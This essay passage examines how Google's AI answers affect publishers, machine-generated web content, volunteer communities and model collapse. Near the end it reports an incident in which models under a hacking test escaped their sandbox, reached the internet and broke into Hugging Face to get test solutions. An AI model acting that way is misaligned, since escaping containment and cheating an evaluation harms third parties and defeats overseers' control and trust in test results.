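Her second claim has some merit. A person who reads the length of the Nile on a page and leaves after five seconds was never going to subscribe, so a newspaper funded by subscriptions can do without many such visits. But a site funded by advertising needs them, because the advertisements load for that person too.

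### Opting out, getting paid and going to court

The most direct remedy is to let publishers opt out of AI answers. For a long time, a publisher could either block Google's crawler and disappear from search, or use a setting that kept its text out of the summaries but also removed the extract under its ordinary link. According to Shopifreaks, Google told French publishers in July that they could now stay out of both AI features without losing their normal place in the results.

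That is a real concession, but it doesn't bring back the clicks. Suppose ten newspapers report the same court ruling and one opts out. Google writes its summary from the other nine, and readers get their answer there. The tenth newspaper still loses the visit, and now it can't be linked in the summary either. Opting out helps a publisher with material nobody else has. Other publishers would have to opt out together for it to work, and each would then be tempted to return and be the only one cited.

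Payment is the second remedy. A 2019 European directive gave press publishers a "neighbouring right", a right close to copyright that lets them charge platforms for reusing their articles. The right does not cover plain links or very short extracts. France wrote the directive into national law within months. In the headings of a report on the press, the French Senate describes "important" difficulties in applying the law and calls AI a new front in the fight over fair pay. France's competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 over its negotiations with publishers, and another €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had used their content for its chatbot Bard without telling them.

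Google has said that AI summaries will count toward these payments, which concedes that publishers should be paid for them. The dispute is now over how much. A fair sum would presumably depend on how often Google uses a publisher's articles and how many visits the publisher loses as a result, and Google holds most of the data on both. Only the press has this right, so the owner of a website about rivers or carpets gets nothing, although Google can summarise those pages just as easily.

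On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into whether Google had abused its dominant position by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse while keeping their place in search. The Commission is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models. MLex's *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews* reports that Benoît Cœuré, the chair of France's competition authority, has told journalists that the authority is looking at AI Overviews too.

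In such a case, the publishers have to show that Google used its hold on search to impose terms they would otherwise have refused. Evidence of lost clicks is not enough, because competition law doesn't protect newspapers from a company that takes their customers by offering something better. Google's July offer of an opt-out weakens the argument about imposed terms for the future, but not for the years before the offer.

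Britain has gone furthest in requiring data from Google. According to Content Caffeine's *What you will (and won't) get in Google's AI Search reporting*, the country's competition regulator published a requirement on 3 June 2026 that gave Google six months to offer opt-outs and to report how often publishers' pages appear in its AI features and how many clicks they get. The regulator rejected publishers' requests for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode and for details of which kinds of query trigger them. Without those details, a British publisher that compares its own searches with and without a summary will run into the same difficulty as Pew.

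The British remedy is the closest of these to the openness that Ertzscheid and his co-authors asked for in 2007, which did not involve paying publishers. By September 2026 he sounded doubtful that anyone could undo the change. In the title of his post on necrotechnics, he wrote that the toothpaste of AI was out of the tube and wished good luck to whoever tried to put it back.

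## A web filled with generated text

Ertzscheid subtitled his 2024 book *Vers un web synthétique* ("Towards a synthetic web"), meaning a web increasingly made up of machine-generated documents. According to the catalogue summary, AI systems bring this about by industrialising document production.

Language models lower the cost of producing articles on an industrial scale. Around 2009, the American company Demand Media paid freelancers about $15 each for short articles on topics people were searching for on Google. An article on how to measure a river therefore had to earn about $15 in advertising to cover the writer's fee. A language model can write a similar article for a few cents at most, so a publisher can profit from a page that hardly anyone visits, and can produce one for every river before anyone searches for it.

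Ertzscheid makes an extreme version of this argument in his July 2026 essay. He writes that everything that can be computed will be, and that Borges's Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, now exists as something machines can activate. The comparison is slightly off because generated pages are mostly fluent and so take longer to sort than Borges's books, nearly all of which are gibberish that a reader can throw away at a glance.

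Spam differs from a synthetic web because it is defined by its purpose, usually to sell something or raise a site's ranking. A synthetic web would contain plenty of spam, but also pages by people who honestly want to help. Ordinary automated pages are also different, because they can draw on real measurements. A program may update a page on the level of the Nile every hour without human help, but it gets the number from a gauge in the river. A language model can write about the river's level when nobody has measured it.

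### How much of the web machines write

According to Position Zéro's *Une page web sur 10 montre des signes d’écriture IA* (2026), the Pew Research Center analysed nearly 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2021 to July 2026. In its July 2026 sample of 10,000 random pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, more than a third did.

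Pew used a detector called Open Pangram. Developers train such a program on texts known to be human or machine-written until it can tell them apart by statistical patterns, many too faint for a reader to notice. The program then scores new pages. Pew also found that between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.79 to 11.19 per 10,000 words, and words such as "delve" more than doubled in frequency. These habits can't show whether a particular text is machine-written, since people have always used dashes and some now pick up the style from what they read.

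The detector makes mistakes too, but Pew's older pages give an idea of how many. Before ChatGPT, it flagged around 1% of pages or fewer in each of the four types of web address that Pew compared. Very few of those can have been machine-written, so 1% is a fair guess at the rate of false alarms. The true share then follows from a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

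Correcting the 10% for detector errors gives about 9% if the detector catches every generated page, and about 11% if it misses one in five. Moderate errors therefore barely change the overall share, but they matter a great deal for the smaller figures. In early 2026 Pew found signs of AI on 9.35% of .com pages and 4.59% of .org pages. It also found them on 1.03% of university (.edu) pages and 0.76% of American government (.gov) pages, but false alarms alone could explain those two figures.

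A random sample also gives a page that nobody opens the same weight as a newspaper's front page. Ertzscheid's phrase fits the newer, commercial part of the web rather well, but Pew's percentages don't measure how much generated text people read.

These figures don't measure harm either. A hydrologist in Khartoum who writes up her own measurements and has a model rework her English may well be counted in the 10%, even though the model improved her page. A careful generated summary can also be better than a careless human one. Position Zéro notes that Google says it does not penalise text merely because AI generated it, which seems the right policy for a search engine meant to give useful results.

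Generated pages can do harm even when each one is accurate, because readers and search engines treat agreement between pages as evidence. Suppose ten teams independently measure the length of a river, each with a typical error of 100 km. The average of their results will typically be off by about 32 km. If a model instead generates ten pages from one team's result, the typical error remains 100 km, but the reader sees ten pages that agree. People copied each other long before AI, but a copied sentence is easy to find with a search. Copying by a model is harder to detect because the model words each page differently. The number of independent sources behind a claim would be a better measure of harm than the share of generated pages, but it is much harder to count.

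### Volunteers and the groups they form

Independent sources need people to produce them, often in groups. In "La fable et le mythe", Ertzscheid argues that AI has a structural capacity to break up groups. When people turn to an assistant first, he says, coordination within the group and the ways its members learn from one another, including by quarrelling, recede and sometimes disappear. In a pun on a computing term, he says coordination now runs as a *tâche de fond* (a background task) when it should be *le fond de la tâche* (the substance of the task).

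He means collective work of every kind. Wikipedia is a good test because its volunteers argue in public and the site keeps a record of their discussions. One form of coordination he mentions is peripheral participation, in which newcomers learn by doing small jobs at the edge of a group. For example, someone might correct a typo in the article on the Nile and a year later be debating where the river starts. People who read the same facts in an AI answer don't see the edit button that would let them start contributing.

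AI companies depend on this work. In *L’IA générative, un nouveau Wikipédia ?*, Vermeirsche and Sanjuan point out that Wikipedia is one of the main sources of training data for language models and that chatbots also consult it when they reply. They add that its volunteers get neither credit nor payment. In August 2025 they asked five online chatbots and three models on their own computer to write two Wikipedia-style articles. One was on the "shield and sword" thesis, the discredited idea that Marshal Pétain only pretended to collaborate with Germany during the Second World War, to shield the French while de Gaulle fought.

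Only ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity recognised the subject at the first request, but ChatGPT invented references. Mistral-small, one of the local models, attributed the thesis to a seventh-century Irish monk. Perplexity did best, with Wikipedia's article as its main source. That article had given an ambiguous and historically discredited account for several years, until volunteers debated it and worked at length to make it reliable.

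The test covered two topics and used models that are now old, and today's systems would surely do better. A stronger model might draw on historians' books rather than just Wikipedia. But people still have to write those books, and for many small subjects the Wikipedia article is the only decent summary.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. It calculated this after improving its bot filters, because much of an apparent surge in readers had come from bots built to look human. The foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. A comparison of two years cannot show how much of the fall each caused. Most readers never edit, so Wikipedia may lose far fewer than 8% of its editors as visits fall.

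The evidence about contributions is stronger for Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had dropped by about 25% relative to the other sites. The drop was not limited to poor or repetitive posts.

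A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on a forum gets an answer sooner, and often a good one. But the next person with the same problem loses the discussion they would have found online. Arcep devotes a section of its January 2026 report to the same issue, asking what future participation has on an internet of human and synthetic content.

This is decent support for Ertzscheid, but generated text has also led volunteers to deliberate together and organise against it. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule allowing immediate deletion of articles with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to works that don't exist. On the French Wikipedia's discussion page, the Bistro, Vermeirsche and Sanjuan found some contributors who reject generative AI outright and others who accept it for "helping to do" but never for "doing instead".

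### Models trained on generated text

These pieces suggest a loop in which companies train models on what people publish and summarise it, fewer people visit and contribute, and generated pages fill the gap. The next models then train on those pages. Ertzscheid describes the flood of generated documents in his book, and in July 2026 he wrote that people teach the machines more than they get back. The title of his Cronos post suggests that Google is consuming the sites that feed it. Other researchers produced the evidence that contributions fall and the work on damage to later models.

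Other French-speaking critics have focused on what generative AI takes from people. Carillon, a researcher in Ertzscheid's field, treats it as a parasite on what people produce in *L'intelligence artificielle générative est un gigantesque parasite*. Kaplan's recent book, as Guillaud summarises it, describes a few companies that have turned everyone's speech into capital and now only need to sell it back. Neither description requires the models to get worse, and generative AI could keep drawing on people's work for a long time even as that work suffers.

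The idea that models trained on generated text will get worse is known as model collapse. Rare facts disappear first, and later models trained only on generated text can't recover them. Suppose one article in a hundred about the world's longest river mentions the Brazilian measurement, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. If the model writes 100 articles, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A second model trained only on those articles could not learn that a dispute exists.

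Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text generated by the first, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

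Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers add generated data to the human data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the answer exactly. If c is the error of the first model and n is the number of models trained so far, then:

- Replacing the old data: error = c × n
- Keeping all the data: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

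After ten rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 10, while keeping all of it multiplies the error by about 1.55. With all the data kept, the multiplier stays below 1.65 after any number of rounds. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

The second case is much closer to reality. New pages don't replace old ones, and AI companies have their own copies of the old web. They also filter what they collect and deliberately generate some training text that they can check, such as code that either runs or doesn't. Models have kept improving while the share of generated pages has grown, so a collapse caused by the models' own output is the least convincing step in the loop.

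Old copies of the web will preserve the 2008 dispute about the Amazon indefinitely, but they can't cover events that haven't happened yet, such as next year's flood or the next council election. A model will still depend on people to investigate those events and publish what they find.

### Necrotechnics

Ertzscheid's post of 6 September 2026 is his broadest text on the subject. Its title links "nécrotechnie", a term formed from the Greek words for "corpse" and "craft", to the crossing of "anthropological informational limits". He presents a model of eleven such limits, which he believes AI is now exceeding.

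Ertzscheid started from a security incident that he saw as the oldest plot in science fiction come true. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off and the models confined to a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one connection they were allowed, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get material that would help them pass the test.

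Ertzscheid writes of a single model, but the Numerama article he quotes describes several. The models used much of their computing power to look for a way onto the internet, then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. He concluded that the incident had crossed a limit.

He calls the limit "entropic". With a warning that he is simplifying, he explains entropy as a fundamental disorder that added information serves to stabilise and organise. That suits a break-in, where software escapes the order people have set for it. It suits generated text less well. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, used entropy to measure how unpredictable a message is:

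H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message. If 90% of pages favour the Nile and 10% the Amazon, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If the Amazon pages disappear, the entropy falls to zero. A web that repeats the most common answer is therefore more orderly in Shannon's sense, even though its readers have lost something. In the July essay Ertzscheid had used a different word, *épuisement* ("exhaustion"), for what AI does to language, signs, images and meaning, and it describes this loss better than "disorder".
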